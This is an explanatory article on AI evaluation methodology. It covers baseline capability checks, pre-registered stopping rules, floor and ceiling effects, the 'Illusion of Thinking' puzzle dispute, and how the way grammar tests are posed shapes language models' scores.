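# Baseline Capability Checks and Pre-Registered Stopping Rules in AI Model Evaluation

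## What a model's failure on a hard test can show

An evaluation of an AI model is a test of what the model can do, usually a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies and governments use the results when deciding how to handle a model, and scholars use them to argue about what kinds of reasoning models can do. Many of these arguments treat a low score on a hard task as evidence that the model lacks the ability the task was supposed to measure.

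Two safeguards from experimental science make that inference safer. The first is a baseline check, in which researchers measure whether the model can do the task in its simplest form before they interpret its results on the harder variant. This helps them avoid mistaking an unsuitable test for a missing ability. The second is a stopping rule, which researchers set before they see the data to limit how long they may keep looking after finding nothing. It guards against findings that appear only because the search was long.

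### Six explanations for one score

Suppose a researcher tests whether a large language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, can plan train journeys. She writes 100 problems, each with a timetable for forty stations. The model must find the fastest route with six changes and return it as a list of train numbers in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. It gets 5 right. The model may be unable to plan, but five other explanations also fit this score, and a simple measurement can help test each one.

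| Explanation | Simple measurement | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Pose the same problems with a free choice of format and ample room for working, and have a person mark the answers | The model solves most of them |
| It lacks a simpler prerequisite, such as reading a timetable | Ask for the next train between two stations | Nearly every answer is right |
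| It cannot meet the format | Supply the correct route and ask for it in JSON | Nearly every list is valid |
| The problems have no solution | Have an expert or a search program solve each one | Every problem has a route |
| The scorer is wrong | Give the scorer correct answers in several legitimate forms, then some wrong ones | It accepts the former and rejects the latter |
| The model did not try | Count refusals, blanks and answers that break off at the length limit | There are almost none |

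The first row differs from the others because no single measurement can establish that a skill is absent. The case for absence gets stronger as evaluators rule out other explanations for the failure.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the way software, games and other environments would respond to an action. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 119 of the 1,632 items, or 7.29%. It refused 1,309 items, mostly because of safeguards against cyber misuse, and each refusal was scored as a failure. The model passed about 37% of the 323 items it did not refuse, but its true ability may be higher or lower than that, since the refused items may have been easier or harder than the rest. Formatting also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 returned readable JSON on only 80% of the JSON items it answered, while five other models did so on 99% or more.

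*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test set for comparing models) made from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and software errors as incorrect so that no model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. This rule is sensible for ranking models, but it makes the score a poor guide to why any one model failed. Length limits can also cause failures. On *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese finance benchmark, some models kept reasoning until they reached the output limit.

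Sometimes a model fails because the test is defective. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. On the three drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 failures to a flawed question, reference answer or grader, and four to the model. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P that support a fourth. The model answered P/(3√6) and the reference solution was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the automatic grader awarded zero.

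On one of these benchmarks, PRISM-Physics, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 7.5% to 84.8% after the corrections. The second score covers only the 74 of 100 questions that the physicists kept, but the model would still have scored about 63% if it had failed the other 26. A more serious limitation is that the physicists reviewed only questions on these three benchmarks that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on every attempt, so they could easily have missed undeserved passes.

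Low scores can reflect real errors rather than artefacts of the test, as most failures did in *ArgGYM* (2026). This benchmark tests reasoning in which a new argument can overturn an earlier conclusion, and a program verifies the answers. Across 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, wrong judgments made up 82.6% of the failures and layout alone accounted for 0.1%. Another 10.4% were unreadable, cut off or missing an answer section, and some of those may contain correct reasoning.

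Disputes over prerequisites last longer because people disagree about what belongs to the skill. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes one about letter puzzles, in which the model sees one string of letters change and must change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and inferred that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which language models do badly without tools. A baseline check would help here, such as asking the model which letter comes two places after K in the shuffled alphabet. If it cannot answer, its failure on the full puzzle is weak evidence about its capacity for analogy.

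### Null results, gates and controls

A null result is a test's failure to find an effect or capability that the researcher looked for. Its value depends on whether the test could have come out otherwise. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, calls a null result without competence "uninformative rather than disconfirming". The study therefore counts a comparison only if the model beats chance by 20 percentage points in the control condition. With six answers to choose from, chance is 16.7%, so the model needs about 37% accuracy in that condition.

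That requirement is a gate, meaning a baseline check with a threshold the researcher sets in advance and a stated consequence if the model or the setup falls below it. In the train example, the gate might be 90 correct answers out of 100 on journeys with one change, and below that the researcher would draw no conclusion about journeys with six. The consequence is essential because, as *TerraceMoE* (2026), a paper on predicting communication costs inside large neural networks, puts it, "a gate whose failure carries no consequence is decoration". *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) keeps its gates out of the averaged score for a related reason. Gates are conditions for drawing any conclusion, and averaging would let a good result elsewhere cancel a failed gate.

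A baseline capability check must also read out the model's answers in the same way as the test that follows it. The vision-language study at first used one readout method to measure competence and another to measure the effect. As a result, some models passed the check although their effect measurement had no signal even in the control condition, and the researchers had to correct this.

Controls check whether the test itself works. A positive control is a case where the researcher knows the effect is present, and it shows that the test can detect the effect. A negative control is a case where she knows the effect is absent, and it shows that the test does not report one anyway. In the train example, the correct answers she gives the scorer are positive controls and the incorrect answers are negative controls. Controls can also be faulty. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026),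 a study of a network that learns from graphs, an early version of the test software reported a positive control that matched the model under examination to four decimal places, because the software had compared the model with itself.

### Floors and ceilings

A sound test can still fail to show a real difference between conditions when scores are too close to the minimum or maximum. These are called floor and ceiling effects. Suppose the researcher adds a distracting paragraph to her six-change problems, on which the model scores 5 out of 100. Even if the distraction completely prevented the model from planning, the score could fall by only five points, and ordinary variation between runs could hide much of that drop. If the model scores 99 on the one-change problems and she adds a hint, the score can rise by only one point, however useful the hint is. On a multiple-choice test with four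 options, the practical floor is 25%, the average score from guessing.

*ArgGYM* compares the observed success rate with the rate expected if errors in the parts of an answer occurred independently. In 13 of 60 combinations of model setting and difficulty, the model solved nothing, and the predicted rate was at most 1.6%. These floor results cannot show whether the errors are independent, because a score of zero fits that prediction about as well as it fits the alternatives.

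A small experiment from 2026 was meant to test whether a number computed from a model's next-token scores, after it had written only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words), would predict how good the finished answer was. The experimenter used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and eight tasks in arithmetic and one-word factual recall. He sampled 64 short openings, had the model complete each one 12 times, and planned to correlate the early number with the share of correct completions. The tasks were too easy, and every completion was correct. A correlation coefficient divides by the standard deviation of each variable, which is zero when all the success rates are identical, so the coefficient was undefined for each task and for all of them together.

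For 17 + 28, the model's answer opened with "45". For a question about France, "Paris" and "Paris." received different early numbers although both always led to success, so the measure was picking up punctuation. The experimenter correctly concluded that his hypothesis remained untested and that he needed tasks on which the first tokens do not settle the answer. He could have learned this before the main run from a short pilot that dropped any task the model always solved.

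### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced the same difficulty with people and animals, and AI researchers have adopted their terms for it. Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Limited memory, distraction and error affect performance, so it never directly reflects competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake but still knows how to conjugate the verb.

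Infants are a harder case because nobody can ask them what they know. Firestone reports that, in puppet shows, they look measurably longer at an object that floats without support. This suggests that they know something about gravity, and that they drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns false beliefs. In the standard test, Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves, someone moves it, and the child says where Sally will look. Three-year-olds usually point to the ball's present location. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, gave 230 children aged three to six a version with four boxes. When three-year-olds knew where the ball had gone, they had an estimated 26% chance of answering correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When they knew only that it had moved, the estimate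 rose to 58%, about the same as for older children. The experimenters also ran what amounts to a baseline check by asking where Sally had first put the ball and discarding every trial on which the child had forgotten.

A child could pass the easier version without thinking about Sally's mind, by pointing to the one box that the story had definitely linked with the ball. Making a test less demanding can introduce this kind of shortcut, so a success needs as much scrutiny as a failure.

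Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for everything a test requires besides the skill it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to show how task demands differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems changes the task demands even if the sums stay the same.

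When researchers have removed a demand that might have hidden an animal's ability, the animal has sometimes succeeded and sometimes still failed. Elephants had done poorly at problems that called for sudden insight. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) suspected that the tools were the problem, because an elephant gripping a stick in its trunk loses much of the smell and touch it uses to find food. They hung fruit out of reach and supplied objects to stand on. In his seventh session, a young male rolled a plastic cube under the fruit and climbed onto it. Two adult females never moved their platform in 28 sessions, so the result shows that an elephant can do this but is little evidence of how many would. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech, but, as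 Firestone recounts, he still failed to acquire its grammar.

Nim's case matters for the main objection to the distinction between competence and performance, which is that a defender of some hidden competence can blame every failure on performance. The defender can answer this objection by naming the obstacle, removing it and accepting the result. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) acknowledges that it is debatable whether the distinction suits AI models at all. Millière and Rathkopf try to avoid appealing to human-like knowledge by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This leaves open which conditions count as ideal, and disagreements about a language model's competence are often entirely about that.

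### The search after a null result

The second problem starts when a researcher gets a null result and keeps changing the configuration until an effect appears. A configuration is the full set of choices for a run: the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the scoring rule and, in experiments on a network's internal activity, the strength of the intervention and the layer (processing stage) it targets. Some of this searching is legitimate elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance, because first attempts often understate what a model can do. But every extra configuration is another chance for noise to pass as a finding, and readers who see only the last one cannot tell how many came before it. Pre-registration is a dated public record of hypotheses, methods and analysis that researchers make before they collect the data. It lets readers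 separate confirmatory analyses, which the researchers fixed before seeing the data, from exploratory ones, which they chose afterwards. A stopping rule, also fixed in advance, sets when to stop collecting data or trying configurations, and what to conclude then. For the train problems, the rule might be to try five prompts and, if none raises the score by ten points, report that prompting made no difference of that size.

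## Puzzles that could not be solved or written out: "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public dispute in 2025 concerned two of the explanations for a low score: that the problem has no solution, and that the model cannot deliver the answer in the required form. It began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working (their "thinking") before they answer. Accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, and the researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that some solutions were too long to write out. Both criticisms are correct, but they explain less of the collapse in accuracy than the critics claimed.

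### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Apple team preferred puzzles to mathematics exams because published exam questions may be in a model's training data, and because the team could make each puzzle harder by increasing its size, N, without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Task | What N counts | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
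| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping, never moving backwards | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too | Actor–agent pairs | Grows roughly in line with N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with N |

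Most of the experiments compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1, but only for accuracy. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program extracted the list of moves from the answer and ran it through a simulator. An attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move or ended in the wrong position.

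On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. Near the size at which their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less thinking, although they had most of their budget left. When the researchers put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, scores still collapsed at roughly the same size.

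The small puzzles served as a rough baseline check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved five-disk Hanoi almost every time, so it understood the rules and could produce answers in the required format. The check was weaker for River Crossing, because the prompt illustrated the answer format with a complete solution for two pairs, which a model could copy. More seriously, the researchers had not established that a model could pass the test at all on the largest puzzles.

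### Six pairs and a boat for three

In River Crossing, the boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for larger numbers. The paper's appendix describes the three-seat boat as the setting for up to five pairs. But the tests also used it for six or more, as *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) pointed out within days, and six pairs cannot cross with three seats.

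The reason is the rule about agents. An actor on a bank with any agent needs their own agent there too. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must therefore be with their own agent, so each bank holds only whole pairs. As long as agents remain on both banks, the boat can carry only whole pairs, and its three seats have room for one. After that pair crosses, a whole pair must bring the boat back, so the round trip leaves the same number of pairs on each bank as before.

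Faster progress is possible only while all the agents are still on the first bank. The actors can go ahead, and three agents can then cross together to join their own actors. One of these three pairs has to return with the boat, which leaves two pairs across. (If all three agents return instead, the group is back at the earlier stage.) So the best possible position before the last agents leave the first bank is two pairs across and the boat back at the start. Those last agents must leave in a single trip. With five pairs, there are three of them, which fills the boat, and the puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. Six pairs leave four agents, too many for the boat's three seats, and larger groups leave even more.

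An ordinary search program can reveal the problem without this argument. A position in the six-pair puzzle is defined by which bank each of the twelve people and the boat are on, so there are at most 2^13, or 8,192, positions. The program can check every position reachable by legal moves and find that none has everyone across. The simulator could not reveal this, because it judged only the solutions that models proposed. If the researchers had first required a reference solver to produce one valid solution for each size, as a positive control for the simulator, the solver would have found none for six pairs.

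The zeros at six pairs and above therefore carry no information about reasoning, but they are only part of the River Crossing result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking already failed at three pairs with a two-seat boat, a puzzle with an 11-move solution, and typically made its first illegal move around the fourth move. Excluding the impossible sizes and the size with its answer in the prompt leaves three, four and five pairs, and the collapse had already begun at three.

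### How long is a Hanoi solution?

Tower of Hanoi has a solution at every size. To move N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^N − 1. For this puzzle, an evaluator needs to check whether a model has room to write the list of moves. The revised version of the rebuttal estimates about ten tokens per move, which seems reasonable for an entry such as [3, 0, 2], with its three numbers, brackets, commas and spaces.

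| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The token budget also has to cover the model's thinking, where the prompt required the complete list of moves whenever the model explored a solution. One full draft and one final answer together take about 20,500 tokens for ten disks and 82,000 for twelve. A model that followed this instruction would run out of tokens at twelve disks. At thirteen, it would run out even if it wrote the list only once and did no other thinking. Failures at those sizes are therefore as uninformative about reasoning as failures at six-pair River Crossing.

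But the collapse came much earlier. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine disks, where a full list of moves takes about 8% of the budget. The position of the errors is also evidence against a shortage of space. The models typically made their first illegal move around move 50 of 255 on eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 on ten disks, whereas a model that runs out of room leaves an unfinished list of legal moves.

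### The rebuttal and its revision

The first version of the rebuttal is dated 10 June 2025. "C. Opus" is the model Claude, and Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They were right about the impossible River Crossing cases. They also wrote that models had scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no example of a model that recognized one.

Their treatment of Hanoi was much worse. They assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence again at every step, so the length grew with the square of the number of moves, to about 5(2^N − 1)² tokens. They concluded that a 64,000-token budget allowed at most seven or eight disks, which happened to match the reported collapse. But the prompt requires only one list of moves. The formula does not yield their figures either, since seven disks would take 80,645 tokens and the limit would be six.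 Eight disks would take 325,125 tokens, more than five times the budget, yet DeepSeek-R1 had solved some eight-disk puzzles.

The revision of Opus and Lawsen's comment, dated 16 June, replaced the formula with ten tokens per move, which moves the limit to 12 or 13 disks. The revision concedes that the collapse comes well before that limit. This concession removes the first version's main argument, that the token limit caused the Hanoi failures.

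Two other arguments do not depend on the formula. The first is that models sometimes stop by choice. Opus and Lawsen cite a replication posted on Twitter in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Evaluators should count such answers separately, as they would refusals. But these answers do not explain the attempts in which a model kept going and made an illegal move, and nobody has published how many failures were of each kind.

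The other argument is an experiment in which Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but give no percentages, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they ran too few trials for a well-powered sample. A larger problem is that a model could reproduce the program from memory, because the recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Apple's team had also already found that giving models the algorithm in the prompt did not improve their results. The Lua test measures only whether a model knows the procedure, which is a different ability from carrying it out for hundreds of steps.

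Lawsen later disowned the piece, at least in part. Kellogg (2025), in a Bluesky thread, quotes a blog post in which Lawsen explains that he had intended "obvious satire". A researcher then told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, and he realised that "I'd messed up". By then the comment had gone viral. Anyone can check the River Crossing argument by hand, so Lawsen's intentions don't affect it, but they are a good reason to give the Lua experiment little weight.

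### Repeating the tests on solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles with the missing checks added. They tested a different reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Apple's prompts with small changes and ten trials per setting.

For Hanoi, they had the model write less at a time. Each prompt showed the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next prompt continued from the resulting position. If output length had caused the collapse, it should now have come at a higher number of disks. Performance did not improve much over the original study, and the model failed consistently from around eight disks. In a second setup, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves so far. This did worse, and struggled from four disks onwards.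 The pair mostly made legal moves but kept looping without reaching the goal.

Stepwise prompting is a good test of the length explanation, but it may cause some failures itself. A model given a half-finished position has to work out where it is in the solution, which it would not need to do if it were following a plan it had made at the start. Ten trials are also few, since a model with a true success rate of one in four would fail all ten about 6% of the time. Still, the result agrees with the arithmetic in the table above, and together they make it very unlikely that the token limit caused the collapse at eight disks.

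For River Crossing, the team tested only solvable combinations, using a published rule that a two-seat boat can get at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat at most five, and a boat with four or more seats any number. They varied the boat from two to four seats and the number of pairs from two to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes about 200 crossings. (The figure in the abstract is "over 100 agent pairs", but the experiments stop at 100.) It also solved the two-seat puzzles with little trouble, apparently including the three-pair puzzle on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed.

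The 100-pair result, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present as evidence of strong reasoning, is less impressive than it sounds because one simple rule solves the puzzle. With a four-seat boat, the solver can send two pairs over, bring one pair back, and repeat. Every position is legal because it contains only whole pairs, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Once a model has found this rule, it has no more searching to do. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where the solver must separate actors from agents in the right order. The model used the most tokens and succeeded least often on these. So even with the impossible puzzles removed, the replication found solvable ones, with solutions of around ten crossings, that were difficult for a strong model of 2025.

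It also showed that N is a poor measure of difficulty for this puzzle. Apple's team had treated the puzzle as getting steadily harder as N increased. With a three-seat boat, it actually goes from hard to impossible, and with a four-seat boat it stays easy throughout.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have also struggled with the same puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was high on small instances but dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, past a threshold that varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. AI companies have since released stronger models, and these results don't show how those would perform.

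Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that a model that carries out an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on familiar patterns should collapse, so they take the sharp drop as a sign of the latter. A formula in their own paper undermines this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a solution of L moves with probability p^L. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% on eight disks corresponds to a p of about 0.993. With the same p, it would solve 81% of puzzles with five disks, 43% with seven, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. A constant error rate of 0.7% per move would thus also produce a sharp drop, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk.

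*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. The models had to give only the first c moves of a ten-disk solution, so the length of the answer changed while the puzzle stayed the same. The disk labels were shuffled to rule out a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed at large c, as in the Apple study, and followed the curve that accumulating small random errors would produce. Experiments can go further by first measuring a model's accuracy on a single step. *LEAD* (2026) provides the optimal strategy and asks for the position after each move, which distinguishes choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

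Whether accumulated small errors count as a failure of reasoning depends partly on the definition. Apple's team could reply that a reasoner who knows the algorithm should check each move and correct slips, and that the models' inability to do this over 255 moves is the limitation they described. That is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the models meet a kind of problem they cannot understand. Similarly, an accountant who makes one slip in 150 entries will rarely complete a thousand without a mistake, and she would need better checking to fix this.

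### Which of the original claims survive

The evidence best supports a narrow claim about execution. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a correct Tower of Hanoi solution beyond about eight disks, even when the prompt included the algorithm, and they left most of their token budget unused. The replication found a similar limit in another model. Apple also supplied an "algorithm" for Checker Jumping, but that test is weaker because the algorithm was a trial-and-error search, which left most of the problem-solving to the model.

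The observation that thinking declines near the point of collapse also holds up, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw tokens per request fall in their stepwise Hanoi tests. The explanation is unsettled. They suggest that a model uses fewer tokens when it treats a task as out of reach, but they did not test that separately. The decline would fit equally well if the model treated a list of a thousand moves as not worth writing.

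The River Crossing results above five pairs must be discarded, along with any average or curve that includes them. The solvable cases are still evidence about the models tested, but they do not show a fundamental barrier, because a model from the same year could solve three pairs with a two-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggested a more modest explanation, that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and the models had seen few of them.

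Checker Jumping has a solution at every size, and five checkers of each colour need only 35 moves, so neither of the missing checks affects it. Yet the models consistently failed on instances that needed at most a few dozen moves, but solved Hanoi puzzles of about a hundred moves more than half the time. A small error rate per move cannot explain that difference if the rate is the same across puzzles. This is the best evidence in the paper that the models' difficulty went beyond the length of the answer, and neither the rebuttal nor the replication tested it.

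## Language tests that required more than the skill they measured

An added burden is obvious when a puzzle requires writing out a thousand moves, but it is harder to notice in a grammar test, where the whole task may be a one-line question. In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether language models had learned some basic rules of English, and much of the disagreement came from how they tested the models. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still face the question of how to test a skill without adding other demands, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have changed part of the answer.

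### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Hu and Frank give the example of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The second sentence is ungrammatical, and a researcher can test in two ways whether a model has learned the rule it breaks.

One way to test whether a model can pick the more grammatical of two sentences is to ask it. Hu and Frank showed the model both sentences, asked which was more grammatically correct, and told it to answer 1 or 2. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, so a model that always answers 1 scores 50%.

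The other way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear gives the probability of the sentence. Here the first four words are identical, so only the last one matters. Suppose that after "Rachelle had bought that" the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.002 and "chairs" a probability of 0.00001 (these numbers are invented). The correct sentence is then 200 times as probable as the other, and the model passes without answering any question.

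Linguists call two sentences like these a minimal pair. The sentences must match closely because probability depends on much besides grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as the product of how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the sentence expresses it correctly. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", probably because people seldom write about several moons. The two sentences in a minimal pair express nearly the same message, so most of the difference in their probabilities comes from the grammar.

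Asking a model about grammar adds further task demands, because the model must know what "grammatically correct" means and convert its preference into a digit. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It would know as much about sentence structure as any other model but could not answer the question.

### Extra demands cost weaker models more

Hu and Frank tested whether such demands affect all models equally. They measured each of four skills with two tests, one with higher demands than the other.

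| Skill | Example | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Give the right option a higher probability than the others |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? | Write the answer | Give $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting wrong answer |
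| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give the word a high probability straight after the passage |
| Grammar | "That chair" or "that chairs" | Say which sentence is more correct | Give the correct sentence a higher probability |

Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 open models from five families. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Their training text ranged from 207 billion to 6 trillion tokens, where the developers had disclosed the amount. All were base models, which have had no additional training to follow instructions. They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training.

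Models generally did worse on the versions with higher demands, and the gap was widest for the smallest models. The link between this gap and model size was statistically significant for analogy, word prediction and grammar, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. Similarly, when Hu and Frank tracked OLMo 7B's analogy and word prediction scores during training, the scores rose earlier on the versions with lower demands.

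The gap did not always narrow as models got larger. In the Pythia family, it stayed about the same at every size on three of the four skills. On the grammar questions, both Pythia and OLMo models scored little better than 50% at every size. Because of this floor effect, they could not have shown a narrowing gap even if larger models in the same families would.

A skill can seem to appear suddenly as models grow if the test's other demands are harder for small models. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, based on the assumption that a model uses its knowledge of grammar when it can follow the question and guesses when it cannot.

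| Parameters | Score by comparing probabilities | Share of questions the model can follow | Score when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80% | 2% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 10% | 53% |
| 10 billion | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 30 billion | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| 100 billion | 96% | 98% | 95% |

The 10-billion model, for example, gets 88% right on the half of the questions it can follow and 50% on the rest, which averages 69%. The models' grammar improved by four points at every step, while their ability to follow the question improved rapidly. A researcher who had only the last column would wrongly think that models have no grammatical ability at 3 billion parameters and have nearly mastered grammar at 30 billion. Hu and Frank's results fit this mechanism, though they do not show that it explains any particular jump that other researchers have reported.

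### Eighty sentences, ten times each

The best-known dispute over asking language models whether sentences are grammatical began with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023). In it, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three OpenAI models, ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model judged 80 sentences ten times each. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half were ungrammatical.

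The models were right 57.2% of the time, when always answering yes would have scored 50%. They answered yes 74.7% of the time. Davinci3 answered yes to 89.1% of the questions and was right on 55.6%. These figures imply that it accepted about 95% of the good sentences and rejected only about one in six of the bad ones. The models were also inconsistent. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to the same sentence differed from its most common answer.

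Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences and were far better than the models at spotting the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models "are not sensitive to the violations behind ungrammatical prompts" and that there was no good reason yet to adopt them as theories of human language.

The comparison favoured the people. They saw an extra instruction to press C for correct or N for not correct. Each person also judged only one construction and saw its ten sentences ten times each, while the models received all eight constructions mixed together. People could therefore notice how the good and bad versions differed, and their accuracy did rise with repetition.

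The researchers also gave the people, but not the models, two very easy sentences, "The new door is red" and "Red is new door the". They excluded 14 people who got either wrong. These sentences would have been a good baseline check for the models too. If davinci3 had accepted "Red is new door the", its other answers would have been weak evidence about its grasp of the finer points of English grammar.

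### The same sentences in pairs

In their reply, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with a new one that differed only in the feature under test, then compared the probabilities the models gave to each. On seven of the eight constructions, the models always or nearly always gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

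The exception was centre embedding, which places one clause inside another. One of the test sentences, slightly shortened, is "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". It is ungrammatical because "the athlete" has no verb; the word "won" is missing after "hired". People did badly on these sentences too, getting 47.1% correct.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the people had accepted sentences of that kind. Some of the disagreement with the key may be ordinary variation in how people speak.

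A second experiment kept the original question but gave the models the exact instructions that people had seen, including the choice between C and N. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were newer than the GPT-3 models, now did better than the people. Davinci3 lost its bias towards yes, but both davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance. The missing instruction can therefore explain davinci3's bias but not its low accuracy.

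The probabilities show that the GPT-3 models were sensitive to most of the violations, which corrects one of Dentella and colleagues' conclusions. The second experiment confirms another, that the models could not judge a sentence when asked to.

### What the critics answered

Dentella's team objected to testing models on pairs of sentences, arguing that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second one for comparison already differs from people. If probability reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should have probabilities above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it. In the GPT-3 data, the best possible cut-off sorted 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when the models were asked directly. The team also pointed out that the test sentences were online before Hu's team tested GPT-4, so GPT-4 might have learned from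 them.

Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why a probability cut-off for grammaticality should fail even for a model with perfect grammar. Every added word lowers a sentence's probability, and so does an unusual message, so a long, correct sentence about something unusual can easily be less probable than a short, faulty one about something ordinary. They tested this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. On minimal pairs, the models preferred the correct sentence about 80% of the time. With unmatched sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 75%, even after they adjusted for length or word frequency.

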